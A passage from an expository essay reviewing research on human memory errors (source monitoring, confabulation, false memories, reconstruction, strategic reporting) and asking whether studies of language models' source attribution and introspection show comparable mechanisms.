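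The same caution may partly explain Lindsay and Johnson's original result, since their source-test group also attributed fewer objects of every kind to the picture, including the real ones. But another study supports the result better than Nuest's thesis does. *Source Memory and Eyewitness Suggestibility in Older Adults* reports a similar experiment with 128 older people, who wrote a description of the picture before and after reading the text. The misleading text caused errors on the yes-or-no test but had no detectable effect on the source test.

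Nuest's thesis also tested students' imagery. After the misleading text, those with vivid imagery said that 30 per cent of the suggested objects had been in the picture, compared with 15 per cent for those with weak imagery. That fits the theory, but the vivid imagers also accepted more objects that had appeared in neither the picture nor the text (18 per cent compared with 7), so they may just have been readier to say yes.

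### Remembering an invented answer

The witness in the hammer example declined to answer. Jennifer Ackil and Maria Zaragoza (1998) studied what happens when people have to. Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2023) describe the experiment in *Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect*, a meta-analysis, or statistical summary of many studies. Children aged 6 to 10 and college students watched nine minutes of a film called *Looking for Miracles*. An interviewer then asked them questions about it, including some about things that clearly hadn't happened. One group had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, while the other answered only when certain.

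Later, both groups took a source test, which asked whether they remembered discussing a detail in the interview and whether they remembered seeing it in the film. Some of those who had guessed remembered seeing things they had made up. The effect was much smaller in the college students than in the children.

These people made source errors on a test that asked about the source, so asking doesn't always prevent such errors. One likely reason for the errors is that inventing an answer creates a richer memory than reading a word in a text does. For example, someone who has to explain where a character was bleeding may picture the character and the wound, and that image has the kind of detail that people associate with things they have seen.

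The effect doesn't always appear. Otgaar and Howe describe a similar experiment with children aged 6 to 8, children aged 10 to 12, and adults, in which forced invention led to false memories a week later only in the youngest group. The effect may take longer to appear when people invent an entire event. In a 2008 study by Quin Chrobak and Zaragoza, people watched a film in which a camp counsellor falls over and knocks food from a table. An interviewer falsely told them that a prank had caused the fall and made them describe the prank. They showed little sign of remembering the prank as real after one week, but they did remember it as real after eight weeks.

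Chrobak and Zaragoza later argued that people are more likely to mistake something they invented for a memory if it explains something they really saw, as the prank explains the fall. Under the source-monitoring theory, the delay might matter too, because people may still remember struggling to think of a prank after a week, but after eight weeks they may have forgotten the struggle and still remember the prank.

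In other experiments, the interviewer responded to some invented answers with a neutral "OK" and told people that others were correct. A week later, people had more false memories of the confirmed answers and were more confident in them.

Kathy Pezdek and colleagues (2007, 2009) compared people who had to answer questions with people who could say they didn't know. They showed a video of a carjacking and asked questions such as what logo was on the suspect's shirt, although the shirt had none. Later, everyone answered the same questions again and was allowed to say they didn't know. People who had chosen to invent an answer the first time were more likely to repeat it than people who had been forced to invent one. Riesthuis and colleagues suggest that the voluntary answers were richer in perceptual detail. But people who could decline probably answered only when something had already come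 to mind, so their answers may have been more convincing to them from the start. The comparison therefore doesn't show that freedom to decline makes an invented memory stronger.

Riesthuis and colleagues conclude that forced invention leads to false memories, but they advise caution. The effect appeared mainly in studies that compared different answers from the same people, and much less in studies that compared separate groups. Also, a question about the logo on a plain shirt implies that there was a logo, and some of the false memories may come from that suggestion rather than from being forced to answer.

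### Real details in false memories

A false memory can also include details that the person actually experienced. In *Compelling Untruths* (2005), James Lampinen and colleagues looked for such details using lists of related words, which often lead people to remember a related word that wasn't on the list. Participants said their thoughts aloud while studying the words and again during the memory test, so the researchers could compare the reasons people gave for a false memory with what they had said about the real words.

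Suppose someone studying the word "pillow" remarks that it reminds them of a hotel. At the test, they claim to remember "sleep", which wasn't on the list, and explain that the word had made them think of a hotel. They did have that thought, but about "pillow". Lampinen and colleagues called this content borrowing, and found evidence of it in more than half of the cases where people said they vividly remembered a word that hadn't appeared. Content borrowing makes diagnostic monitoring much less useful, because a borrowed detail is as rich as any other real memory.

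Borrowing may also affect whether people think they saw an object. *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*, by Henkel and Franklin, reports three studies in which people were more likely to claim they had seen an object they had only imagined if it was related in meaning to something they had really seen, or looked like it, as a lollipop looks like a magnifying glass. The more seen objects an imagined one resembled, the more errors people made. So the evidence for one memory's source can come partly from other memories. In the hammer example, a real red-handled spade in the shed could have made the imagined hammer more convincing.

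Mark Reinitz and colleagues studied a more extreme case, in which every part of a false memory is real. In a 1992 paper, *Memory-Conjunction Errors*, they showed people items, including faces, and then tested them on new ones made by recombining parts of the originals. A test face might have the hair of one studied face and the mouth of another. People often said they had seen these recombined faces, and said so less often about faces that included new features. They seemed to have remembered the features better than which ones went together.

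In a later study (1994), Reinitz and two other colleagues had some people study faces while doing another task. With full attention, people accepted the original faces more often than the recombined ones. With divided attention, they accepted both about equally often. They could still recognise features but not which combinations they had seen. This agrees with Johnson and Mitchell's account, in which distraction weakens the links between the features of an event. The error is the human counterpart of misbinding, although it occurs in memory, after the faces have gone.

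Ball and colleagues explain how people can avoid such errors. Suppose someone has studied "blackmail" and "jailbird" and then sees "blackbird" on the test. Both halves are familiar, which suggests that the word was studied. Remembering that "black" came with "mail" is a reason to reject it. As their paper's title indicates, people differ in how well they use this kind of disqualifying memory, and the differences help explain who mistakes recombined words for studied ones.

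### Remembering beyond the edge of a photograph

The errors so far could take days or weeks to develop, but Helene Intraub argues that something similar can happen almost at once. In *Wide-Angle Memories of Close-Up Scenes* (1989), she and Michael Richardson showed people photographs for 15 seconds each and later asked them to draw what they remembered. Nearly all the drawings included more of the scene than the photograph had, an effect Intraub called boundary extension. If the edge of the picture cut off a dustbin, for instance, people might draw the whole bin with some space around it.

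According to Intraub, people always understand a photograph as part of a scene that continues beyond its edges. While looking at a close-up of the bin, they also expect the fence and pavement to continue outside the frame. What they see and what they expect form a single representation of the scene. When the picture disappears, they have to judge which parts they saw, and they wrongly include some of what they only expected. On this view, boundary extension is a source-monitoring error. The nearby fence is easy to confuse with what was visible because it is strongly implied and takes no effort to imagine.

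The error doesn't need a long delay to develop, which counts against ordinary forgetting as the explanation. In 2008, Intraub and Christopher Dickinson interrupted a photograph for about a twentieth of a second and then brought it back. People still tended to judge the returning picture as too close up, which implies that they remembered a wider view. This result alone can't show that they were misjudging the source of what they remembered.

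Boundary extension is also less universal than it once seemed. Most of the early experiments used close-ups of a few objects. In *Boundaries Extend and Contract in Scene Memory Depending on Image Properties*, Wilma Bainbridge and Chris Baker (2020) tested 2,000 people on 1,000 more varied pictures. Contraction, where people remember less of the scene than they saw, was as common as extension. Pictures centred on an object tended to produce extension, while wider views tended to produce contraction.

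This is a serious problem for Intraub's explanation, at least as a general account, because mistaking an expected strip of pavement for a visible one can add to a remembered scene but can't remove anything from it. One alternative is that memory shifts towards a typical viewing distance, which would make close-ups seem wider and distant views seem closer. Bainbridge and Baker also found both errors when people copied a picture that was still in front of them, so some of the distortion may come from how people perceive or draw a picture rather than from memory. Source errors could still contribute to extension in close-ups, but they aren't needed to explain the whole pattern.

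### Confabulation after brain damage

Healthy people's source errors are usually about particular details. *Brain Mechanisms of Reality Monitoring* places these everyday errors at one end of a range that extends to symptoms of mental illness, such as hallucinations. Clinical confabulation, in which patients sincerely give false accounts of their own lives, can be as severe as those symptoms. It can follow a burst aneurysm in the anterior communicating artery, which supplies parts of the frontal lobes. It also occurs in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder usually linked to heavy drinking and a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1).

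Clinicians usually distinguish provoked from spontaneous confabulation. Provoked confabulations come in reply to a question or a memory test. They are common in people with amnesia, and many researchers regard them as a normal response to a poor memory. Michael Kopelman (1987) found similar errors when healthy people tried to recall a story after a long delay. Spontaneous confabulations are rarer. Patients produce them without prompting, and some act on them. The neurologist Armin Schnider described a 58-year-old woman who insisted on leaving to feed her baby, although her child was over 30.

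Morris Moscovitch explains this as a failure of the checks on retrieval. A cue such as "your wedding" can bring memories to mind automatically, and healthy people then search further and test what they find against what else they know. One of Moscovitch's patients said he had been married for about four months and had four children, all adults. When Moscovitch asked how that was possible, the patient said they were adopted. He knew enough to reject the four months, but he used that knowledge only when challenged, and then he invented an explanation to keep his first answer.

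Schnider thinks spontaneous confabulation involves a more specific, earlier failure. The brain constantly retrieves memories that have nothing to do with the present. Normally, the posterior orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, filters them out before a person is aware of them. When this filter fails, an old memory feels as though it concerns the present. The woman's memory of having a baby to feed was real but decades out of date.

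Schnider and colleagues showed patients a series of pictures and asked whether each one had already appeared in that series. They then showed the same pictures in a new series, with different ones repeated. Every picture was now familiar, so patients had to judge whether they remembered it from the current series or the earlier one. Spontaneous confabulators wrongly said yes far more often in the later series than in the first. Other patients with amnesia, including some who gave provoked confabulations, did not show the same increase.

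The result is good evidence that spontaneous confabulators have trouble telling which memories apply now, but it is harder to explain all confabulation that way. Some patients invent events or give false accounts of history or fairy tales, and outdated memories of their own lives can't be the source of these errors. Moscovitch's theory covers these cases more easily, because a failure to check could let through any kind of error. That breadth also makes the theory harder to test, since almost any false statement might count as one the patient failed to check. The two explanations may apply to different patients, but the controlled evidence is still too limited to tell.

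## How does human memory fill in missing detail?

Healthy people also have gaps in their memories, and they often fill them with something plausible without noticing. Psychologists call this reconstruction, because the person rebuilds an event from partial traces and general knowledge. The idea goes back to Frederic Bartlett's *Remembering* (1932), which describes how English readers retold a Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts". They tended to leave out the parts that made little sense to them and to replace unfamiliar details with familiar ones, so canoes became boats.

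Bartlett explained this with schemas. *The Nature and Functions of Schemas* (Brewer and Nakamura, 1984) describes schemas as high-level mental structures that help explain how old knowledge affects what people take in. A schema for an office might include a desk, a chair and some books.

### An office without books

William Brewer and James Treyens had tested this a few years earlier, in *Role of Schemata in Memory for Places* (1981). Thirty students each waited for about 35 seconds in what looked like a graduate student's office. The experimenter then took them to another room and asked them to write down everything they could remember about the office. It had a desk, chairs, and some odd things such as a skull and a toy top, but Brewer and Treyens had left out books. Of the 30 students, 29 remembered the desk, eight remembered the skull, and nine remembered books.

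In all, people recalled 88 different things, and 19 of them weren't there. A textbook from Macmillan lists a filing cabinet, a telephone and a coffee cup among those 19. The share of false statements was probably lower than 19 in 88, because each object counts only once in that figure, whether one person mentioned it or 29 did, as with the desk.

Themantic Education's *Key Study* raises the objection that these students may not have remembered any books, and may just have written down what they would expect an office to contain. To address this, researchers distinguish recollection, in which a person brings back specific details of seeing something, from familiarity, a sense of having come across it before without those details. Lampinen, Copeland and Neuschatz (2001), in *Recollections of things schematic*, set up a similar office and asked people whether they remembered seeing each object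 or just knew it had been there. Summing up the wider research on schemas, Lew and Howe conclude that people are more prone to falsely recollect things that fit a schema than things that don't. So some people probably do feel that they remember seeing the books, though nobody can say how many of the nine did.

The office was also misleading, because most real offices contain books and this one did not. In an ordinary office, expecting books would usually have produced a correct answer. Steyvers and Hemmer (2012), in *Reconstruction from Memory in Naturalistic Environments*, argue that experiments with unrepresentative material are unlikely to reveal much about how memory works in natural settings.

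### A word that wasn't on the list

Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, produced false memories at a higher rate using only lists of words. Students heard twelve words such as "bed", "rest" and "awake", all associated with "sleep", which wasn't on the list. When they wrote down the list straight afterwards, they included the missing word 40 per cent of the time, and 55 per cent of the time in a second experiment with more lists. On a later recognition test, students accepted the missing words about as often as the words they had heard, and usually said they remembered hearing the missing words.

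Some word lists produce false memories much more often than others. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*. At least 60 per cent of people falsely recalled "sleep" after hearing its list, but only about 10 per cent falsely recalled "king".

There are two main explanations. According to the activation account, hearing "bed" brings "sleep" to mind, perhaps unconsciously, and each further word adds to the effect. The person then fails to realise that "sleep" came from their own thoughts, which is a source-monitoring error. Fuzzy-trace theory, developed by Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna, holds that people store a verbatim trace of the list's exact words and, in parallel, a gist trace of their general meaning. "Sleep" fits the gist, so people accept it unless the verbatim trace is good enough to rule it out.

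Many findings fit both explanations. For example, people make fewer errors when they hear the words more slowly, which could be because they have more to check a word against or because their verbatim traces are better. A list with no single theme is a more useful test. In 2005, Keith Hutchison and David Balota used lists that drew on two meanings of the missing word. A list for "fall" might combine "autumn" and "season" with "stumble" and "trip". These lists caused about as many false memories as ordinary ones, which is hard to explain if the errors come from the gist.

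Roediger and three colleagues also found support for activation when they compared 55 word lists in 2001. People falsely recalled the missing word more often when the words on the list called it to mind more readily (a correlation of 0.73). This isn't strong evidence against fuzzy-trace theory, because lists that readily call the missing word to mind usually have a clearer theme as well.

Fuzzy-trace theory better explains what happens over time. After a few days, people have forgotten more of the real words than of the false ones, as expected if gist outlasts exact wording. Activation fades quickly, so the association account needs a further assumption, such as that people consciously thought of "sleep" during the list and remember having thought of it. Overall, association seems to be the better explanation of which words people falsely recall, and gist of why the errors last.

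### Combining a trace with an average

Neither theory predicts how far a memory will shift towards what is typical. Hemmer and Steyvers (2009), in *A Bayesian Account of Reconstructive Memory*, use a formula for this that builds on work by Janellen Huttenlocher and colleagues. It applies Bayes' rule to a quantity, such as the size of an apple, instead of to a category such as a hydrant's colour:

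$$\text{estimate} = w \times \text{trace} + (1 - w) \times \text{category average}$$

$$w = \frac{1/\sigma_m^2}{1/\sigma_m^2 + 1/\sigma_0^2}$$

Here $\sigma_m$ is the typical error in the trace, and $\sigma_0$ is how much members of the category vary. As the trace gets noisier, $w$ falls and the estimate moves towards the average.

Suppose apples average 8 cm across with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and someone's memory traces are typically wrong by 2 cm. Then $w$ is 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 0.2. For a trace of 11 cm, the best estimate is 0.2 × 11 + 0.8 × 8, or 8.6 cm. If the traces were typically wrong by only 0.5 cm, $w$ would be 0.8 and the estimate would be 10.4 cm.

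It may seem odd to discount a memory this heavily, but with such poor traces it pays off for nearly every apple. These are the typical (root-mean-square) errors in centimetres:

| Real size of the apple | Using the trace alone | Combining trace and average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 cm | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 10 cm | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 11 cm | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| All apples | 2.0 | 0.9 |

Combining the two makes the estimate worse only for apples more than about 2.4 cm from the average, or roughly one in 70. For those apples, the person will also be too confident. For an estimate of 8.6 cm, the formula gives a 95 per cent chance that the real size was between 6.8 and 10.4 cm, but the apple was 11 cm. The range is as narrow as it would be for an ordinary apple because its width depends only on $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_0$, which don't change when the apple is unusual.

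To test the model, Hemmer and Steyvers showed 25 students pictures of fruit, vegetables and meaningless blue shapes for two seconds each. The students later adjusted each picture to the size they remembered. They made small things too large and large things too small, as the formula predicts. Knowledge of particular objects mattered too. When two vegetables had appeared at the same size on the screen, students remembered the one that was small for its kind as slightly larger than the one that was big for its kind. There was no such difference for the blue shapes, which have no usual size.

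But students' memories of size were pulled towards the average more strongly for shapes than for fruit. If one shape was 10 cm larger than another, students remembered a difference of only about 6 cm, compared with about 9 cm for fruit. The basic formula predicts the opposite, because people have only a vague idea of how large a shape should be. Hemmer and Steyvers revised the model to assume that unfamiliar things leave noisier memory traces. This is plausible, but they added the assumption after seeing the results and checked only that the revised model produced the right general pattern.

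Average errors also can't show whether each student blended the memory trace with the usual size every time. A student who remembered some sizes well and guessed the usual size for the rest would produce much the same averages.

### Regenerating the predictable parts

*A generative model of memory construction and consolidation* (Spens and Burgess, 2024) presents a neural-network model of how a brain might do this with whole scenes. One network models the hippocampus, the brain structure that people need to form new memories of events. It stores a scene after one exposure and can retrieve the whole scene from a fragment. When it receives random noise, it retrieves one of its stored scenes, which simulates how the hippocampus replays experiences during rest.

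These replays train a second network, a variational autoencoder, which stands in for parts of the cortex. It learns to compress each image into a few numbers, called latent variables, and to rebuild the image from them. With so few numbers, it has to learn what the images have in common, which gives it something like a schema. After training on 10,000 replayed images, it could fill in the rest of an image when given part of it.

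In the fuller version of the model, each memory relies on both networks from the start. Spens and Burgess give the example of someone who sees an unfamiliar animal in a forest. The second network predicts the trees well but the animal badly, so the hippocampus stores the animal in detail and needs only the latent variables for the trees. To recall the scene, the model rebuilds a typical forest from the latent variables and then overlays the stored details.

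The researchers tested this on computer-generated pictures of simple objects in a room, with white squares added as the surprising detail. The model stores a detail only if its prediction error is above a set threshold. Raising the threshold reduced the storage needed but made the recalled pictures more typical and less accurate.

The model reproduces several human memory errors:

- Handwritten digits look more like standard examples after recall, and different examples of the same digit look more alike.
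- Scenes shift towards the usual viewing distance, which produces both boundary extension and boundary contraction.
- A blurred shape comes back as a cube if the researchers store it with the concept "cube", and as a sphere if they store it with "sphere". People who draw an ambiguous sketch from memory make a similar error when they have seen it with a label.
- After training on simple stories, the model often recalls the missing word from Roediger and McDermott's lists, and does so more often when the list is longer, as people do.

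The second result is an advantage over Intraub's explanation of boundary extension, which can't account for contraction. But nearly any system that compresses images by learning what is typical would shift them towards the typical, so these results are weak evidence for the brain regions in the model. The images were also very simple, and Spens and Burgess didn't simulate forgetting in the hippocampus or limits on its capacity.

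It is less clear that the model explains why students recalled books that weren't there. If the second network predicts books on a shelf and the shelf is bare, that is a prediction error, like the skull, and the model should store it. One possible explanation is that the students never looked closely at the shelves. There would then be no error to store, and the schema would supply the books at recall.

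Another model, described in *A model of semantic completion in generative episodic memory* (2021), stores exact copies of selected parts of a compressed image and fills in the rest from general knowledge. A more recent model, in *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation*, stores 500 short stories as gist, rebuilds them, and trains its generative network on the rebuilt versions. Its later retellings are closer to the originals but still contain distortions.

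Spens and Burgess also suggest that a scene would feel familiar if the second network predicts it well, while recollection would require unique details from the hippocampus. They cite evidence that patients with damage limited to the hippocampus can do badly when asked, yes or no, whether they have seen similar-looking items before, but can still choose the most familiar item from a set.

### Withholding an answer

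People can choose not to report what comes to mind. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, propose that a person finds the best available answer, judges how likely it is to be right, and gives it only if that probability passes a threshold. They distinguish accuracy, the share of given answers that are right, from quantity, the share of all questions answered correctly. These correspond to precision and recall.

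In their first experiment, students answered 60 general-knowledge questions and rated their confidence in each answer. At this stage they had to answer everything, even if they were guessing. They then went through the questions again and could leave any of them blank. One group earned a shekel for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer, while another group lost ten for each wrong answer. These are the percentages for students who had to produce the answers themselves:

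| | Had to answer | Could withhold, small penalty | Could withhold, large penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 46.7 | 76.4 | 88.1 |
| Quantity | 46.7 | 38.0 | 38.5 |

The students changed hardly any answers between the two rounds, so nearly all of the improvement came from leaving out answers that were probably wrong. The larger penalty didn't seem to lower quantity, but the group given that penalty happened to know more to begin with. After adjusting for this, Koriat and Goldsmith found that the larger penalty did lower quantity.

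The students also set their thresholds sensibly. With a small penalty, the best strategy was to give any answer that was more likely right than wrong, and their estimated threshold was about 50 per cent. With the large penalty, the best strategy was to give an answer only if its probability $p$ of being right satisfied $p > 10(1-p)$, which means $p$ above about 91 per cent. Their threshold rose to about 80 per cent.

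This works only if people can tell which of their answers are doubtful. In a second experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith included questions that tend to produce confident mistakes, such as the capital of Australia, which many people think is Sydney. They also put together a set of ordinary and very hard questions that students got right about as rarely as the misleading ones. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

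| | Had to answer | Could withhold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary questions | 27.9 | 75.0 |
| Misleading questions | 11.8 | 21.0 |
| Ordinary and very hard questions | 11.2 | 63.0 |

Students knew equally little in the last two rows, but they could improve their accuracy only when they could tell which of their answers were weak. On the misleading questions, nearly four in five of their answers were still wrong, even though the penalty for a wrong answer equalled the reward for a right one. "Sleep" is probably like a misleading question in that people can't tell their memory is weak, since those who falsely recognise the word usually say they recollect hearing it.

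The results also show a limit of signal detection theory. A low $d'$ might mean that someone remembers little, or that they can't tell their good answers from their bad ones. Koriat and Goldsmith point out that the theory treats these as the same thing, whereas their experiment distinguishes them.

### Giving a coarser answer

Someone who can't answer a question precisely can give a less precise answer instead of none. A witness who can't say that an accident happened at 5:17 may still be able to say that it was between 5:00 and 5:30. Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002), in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, call the precision of an answer its grain size. They had 40 students answer each of 40 numerical questions twice. For the fall of the Berlin Wall, for example, students gave a two-year interval and a ten-year interval. They then chose which answer they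 would give as an expert witness before a government committee.

The precise answers were right 32 per cent of the time and the coarse ones 75 per cent. When students chose which to give, they were right 59 per cent of the time. They chose the precise answer for 41 per cent of the questions, and half of those answers were right. For the other questions, the precise answer would have been right only 21 per cent of the time. So the students were fairly good at judging when to be vague, but they could have been much more accurate by being vague more often.

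Part of the reason is overconfidence. In a second experiment, Goldsmith and colleagues asked another 32 students how likely each answer was to be right. The students' estimates averaged 45 per cent for precise answers, of which 28 per cent were right, and 71 per cent for coarse answers, of which 65 per cent were right. Even the precise answers they were completely certain of were wrong 31 per cent of the time. At the same level of confidence, a coarse answer was about 26 percentage points more likely to be right than a precise one, so students didn't allow enough for the extra risk of being precise.

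Students may also have accepted some of that risk deliberately, because a vague answer, such as a forecast that inflation will be between 0 and 80 per cent, can be useless. In the 2002 experiments, students mostly seemed to give the precise answer if they were confident enough in it and the coarse one otherwise. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting* that people also want an answer to be informative enough to be worth giving. Someone who knows very little may have no answer that is both likely to be right and precise enough to be useful, so if they answer at all, they have to give up one or the other.

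All these experiments tested general knowledge, and memory for events may work differently. Goldsmith, Koriat and Pansky (2005), in *Strategic regulation of grain size in memory reporting over time*, point out that people often remember the gist of an event after forgetting the details, which gives them a good reason to become vaguer as time passes. A 1996 study by Ronald Fisher suggests that they do. People described a filmed robbery either soon after watching it or 40 days later. The later descriptions were less precise, but both sets contained about the same number of statements, and about 90 per cent of the statements in each were right.

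## Does the human research explain the model's errors?

The witness in the hammer example mistook something she had pictured for something she had seen. If MiniGPT-4 took the aeroplane's white and blue paint from expectation, its error starts in the same way. But it is the same kind of error only if the model's internal state carries signs of where a detail came from, and something uses those signs before the model writes the detail. Most of the relevant experiments use short text questions or single words, not captions.

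### Evidence and expectation in one answer

Both sources affect what a model writes. Golovanevsky and colleagues showed models recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and worked out which answer each layer favoured by converting its internal state into words as if it were the last layer. When they asked LLaVA-NeXT what colour most strawberries are, the usual colour gained probability in the middle and late layers, but the visible colour often then overtook it. When they asked about "this" strawberry, the visible colour was ahead by the middle layers and usually stayed ahead.

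Lietzow and colleagues found the opposite order when they copied internal states from one run into another. The visible colour could change the final answer from earlier layers than the usual colour could. The two methods measure different things, so both results may be right, but it isn't settled which colour has its effect first. Either way, a single pass through the model carries information about both colours.

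The models' most common mistake in these experiments was to give the colour in the picture when asked for the usual colour. They reported something in the picture as a general fact, which is the reverse of the witness's mistake.

People also rely more on expectation as the memory trace gets noisier. Neither study varied how clear the colour was, so they can't show whether models do the same.

### Signs of where an answer came from

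In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) looked for such signs in three language models with 7B to 8B parameters. They asked each model for a name from a Wikipedia passage without showing it the passage. If the model got the name right, they deleted it from the passage, so the model could only supply it from training. Otherwise they left the name in, so the model could only take it from the passage. The model then read the passage and completed a sentence with the name.

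A simple classifier could distinguish the two cases using the model's internal state. Its F1 was about 0.92 at the first token of the answer and about 0.95 at the end of the name. A classifier given only the words of the passage scored about 0.65.

The two groups of names also differed in familiarity, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell well-known names from obscure ones. One check suggests that it learned more than that. When a model could have answered from either the passage or its training, the classifier attributed 87 per cent of the answers to the passage. A classifier that detected only familiarity would have attributed them to training.

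But the classifier also seems to respond to whether the answer appears in the passage. When Brink and colleagues used an unrelated passage that contained the answer, the score fell to 0.72. A classifier that relies on matching words would have nothing to match in an image, because a picture of a blue strawberry doesn't contain the word "blue".

The closest text equivalent of a blue strawberry is a passage that contradicts what the model learned in training. On questions with such passages, the classifier scored 0.77 to 0.81, still better than an earlier classifier from *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024).

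Research on whether a model's internal states reveal that its answer is correct gives another reason for caution. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that ten simple features of the visible answer predicted correctness at least as well as classifiers with access to the internal state. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) finds that internal states early in the reasoning add little across questions once the prediction accounts for difficulty, though they still help to separate right and wrong answers to the same question. Brink and colleagues' text-only check used the passage, not the answer, so it's unclear how much the name alone revealed. Language models probably carry some trace of whether an answer came from the prompt or from training, but this is weak evidence that they carry one for a detail such as the colour of an aeroplane.

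### Asking the model afterwards

A classifier is an outside tool, so the trace matters for source monitoring only if the model itself uses it. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) found that it can. They gave four models of 7B to 32B parameters a one-sentence document and a simple question. If the document gave Tokyo as the capital of France, the models were instructed to answer "Tokyo". If it was about something else, they had to answer from training. The researchers then asked the models whether the answer had come from "context" or "knowledge".

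As a model reads and writes, it stores vectors for each token, which it can use when processing later tokens. Afendulev and colleagues edited these vectors after models had answered a question but before asking them where the answer came from. Removing the document's vectors, or replacing them with those of an irrelevant document, never changed the source the models reported, even though they could quote the replacement. The researchers then took pairs of runs with the same question and answer but different documents, and copied the vectors for the question and answer from one run to the other. Every report changed to match the run the vectors came from. So the models reported their source using something left over from producing the answer, not by checking the document again.

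This is the best evidence that language models have something like a source memory. The models' reports were usually as expected, too. But the documents were only one sentence long, and Afendulev and colleagues don't claim that such reports are reliable in general. The trace may also record only that a supporting document was available. A model given the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" answers "Paris" and reports "context" as its source, but it would have given the same answer without the document. Similarly, a model that calls a banana yellow in a caption may be relying on the image or on what it already knew about bananas.

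The trace may also affect which source a model uses. Afendulev and colleagues found a direction in the stored vectors that distinguishes answers with a supporting document from answers without one. When they pushed the two smaller models along this direction while the models were answering, 51 to 85 per cent of the answers switched to the other source, against the instructions. This selection happens before the model writes, but it is different from checking whether a detail came from the source, and the experiment provides no evidence of such a check.

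### Telling its own words from the user's

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a standard human test for six open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families. The user gave the model either a pair of words to copy or a single word to pair with one of its own. The model then had to say whether the second word was the user's or its own.

The models identified their own words perfectly when the question came in the same exchange. This is a weak test of memory, since the word and the request for it were still in the text.

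In a second experiment, the models worked through a whole block of word pairs before any source questions. Without feedback, they were right about 76 per cent of the user's words and 38 per cent of their own:

| | Model said "the user's" | Model said "my own" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user's words | 76% | 24% |
| The model's own words | 62% | 38% |

Random guessing would give about 50 per cent in every cell. The models scored 38 per cent on their own words and attributed the other 62 per cent to the user, so they were biased towards answering "the user said it". If that answer counts as a yes, the hit rate is 76 per cent and the false-alarm rate is 62 per cent, which gives a $d'$ of about 0.4 and a $c$ of about −0.5.

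Most of that small sensitivity probably came from Llama 3.3 70B, which had a $d'$ of 2.0 in shorter conversations and 1.6 in longer ones. Most of the other models were close to zero. One version of Gemma 3 27B attributed all of its own words to the user in 376 of 400 conversations.

The models' confidence didn't help to tell right judgements from wrong ones. On a scale from 1 to 6, it averaged only 0.001 points higher for right judgements across all the delayed tests. When Gemma 3 12B received feedback after each judgement, its $d'$ fell to −0.95 in the shorter conversations, which means that it tended to name the wrong source. A model with no information about the source would score around zero, so this one probably had some information and used it backwards.

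People doing similar tasks also tend to attribute words they imagined to someone else, but they do so more often when the two words are closely related, presumably because a related word comes to mind with little effort. Ranjan and colleagues found that relatedness had at most a very small effect on the models' accuracy, and that related words were slightly easier for the models to copy correctly. The reported accuracy analysis combines the models' own words with the user's, so it only partly tests for the human pattern. Still, relatedness should have mattered more if the models inferred a word's source from signs of mental effort.

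The delay also works differently because a person has to remember the earlier words, whereas a model normally has the whole conversation in its input. Ranjan and colleagues left the maximum input length at their software's default, so the software may have cut the early turns from some conversations. Llama 3.3's good scores make it less likely that missing turns explain all the errors.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models would disown words that someone else had put in their replies. Lindsey showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and filled in the reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said the word was an accident. But if Lindsey had inserted the internal pattern for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence,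 the model was more likely to accept the word as its own and make up a reason for choosing it. Inserting the pattern after the reply didn't have this effect.

This again suggests that a model's report depends on its state before the reply, but the report may not involve remembering an intention. The inserted pattern could have made the sentence seem to be about bread, which would make "bread" a reasonable reply.

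### Noticing an inserted concept

Lindsey also told the models that a researcher might insert a "thought" into their internal state, and asked whether they detected one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected the insertion and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without an insertion, it never reported one.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an insertion in 54 per cent of its coherent replies, but it named the right concept at most 14 per cent of the time at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 75 per cent were "apple". Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, and correct ones usually came later. When the researchers stopped the insertion before the reply began, the model still detected it about as often but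 mentioned the right concept less.

These replies look a bit like partial confabulation, because the model is right that something is there but gives a common, wrong answer about what it is. The cause could be quite different, since "apple" fills in the content of an artificial disturbance, not a detail of a picture.

Sceptics doubt that the models notice anything about their internal states. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that inserting a concept into Llama 3.1 8B made it more inclined to say yes to any question, including whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The shift was almost the same when the question was about inserted thoughts. But the model could also identify which of ten sentences carried the insertion up to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance, and a general tendency to say yes can't explain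 that. The model might still have done this without any knowledge of its own state, if the disturbed sentence attracted more of its attention.

*Introspection or entropy?* reports a similar problem in 14 open models. A model was no more likely to say yes to a question about "oceans" when the inserted concept was "oceans" than when it was "masquerades". Insertions generally weakened confident answers, moving "no" towards "yes" and "yes" towards "no".

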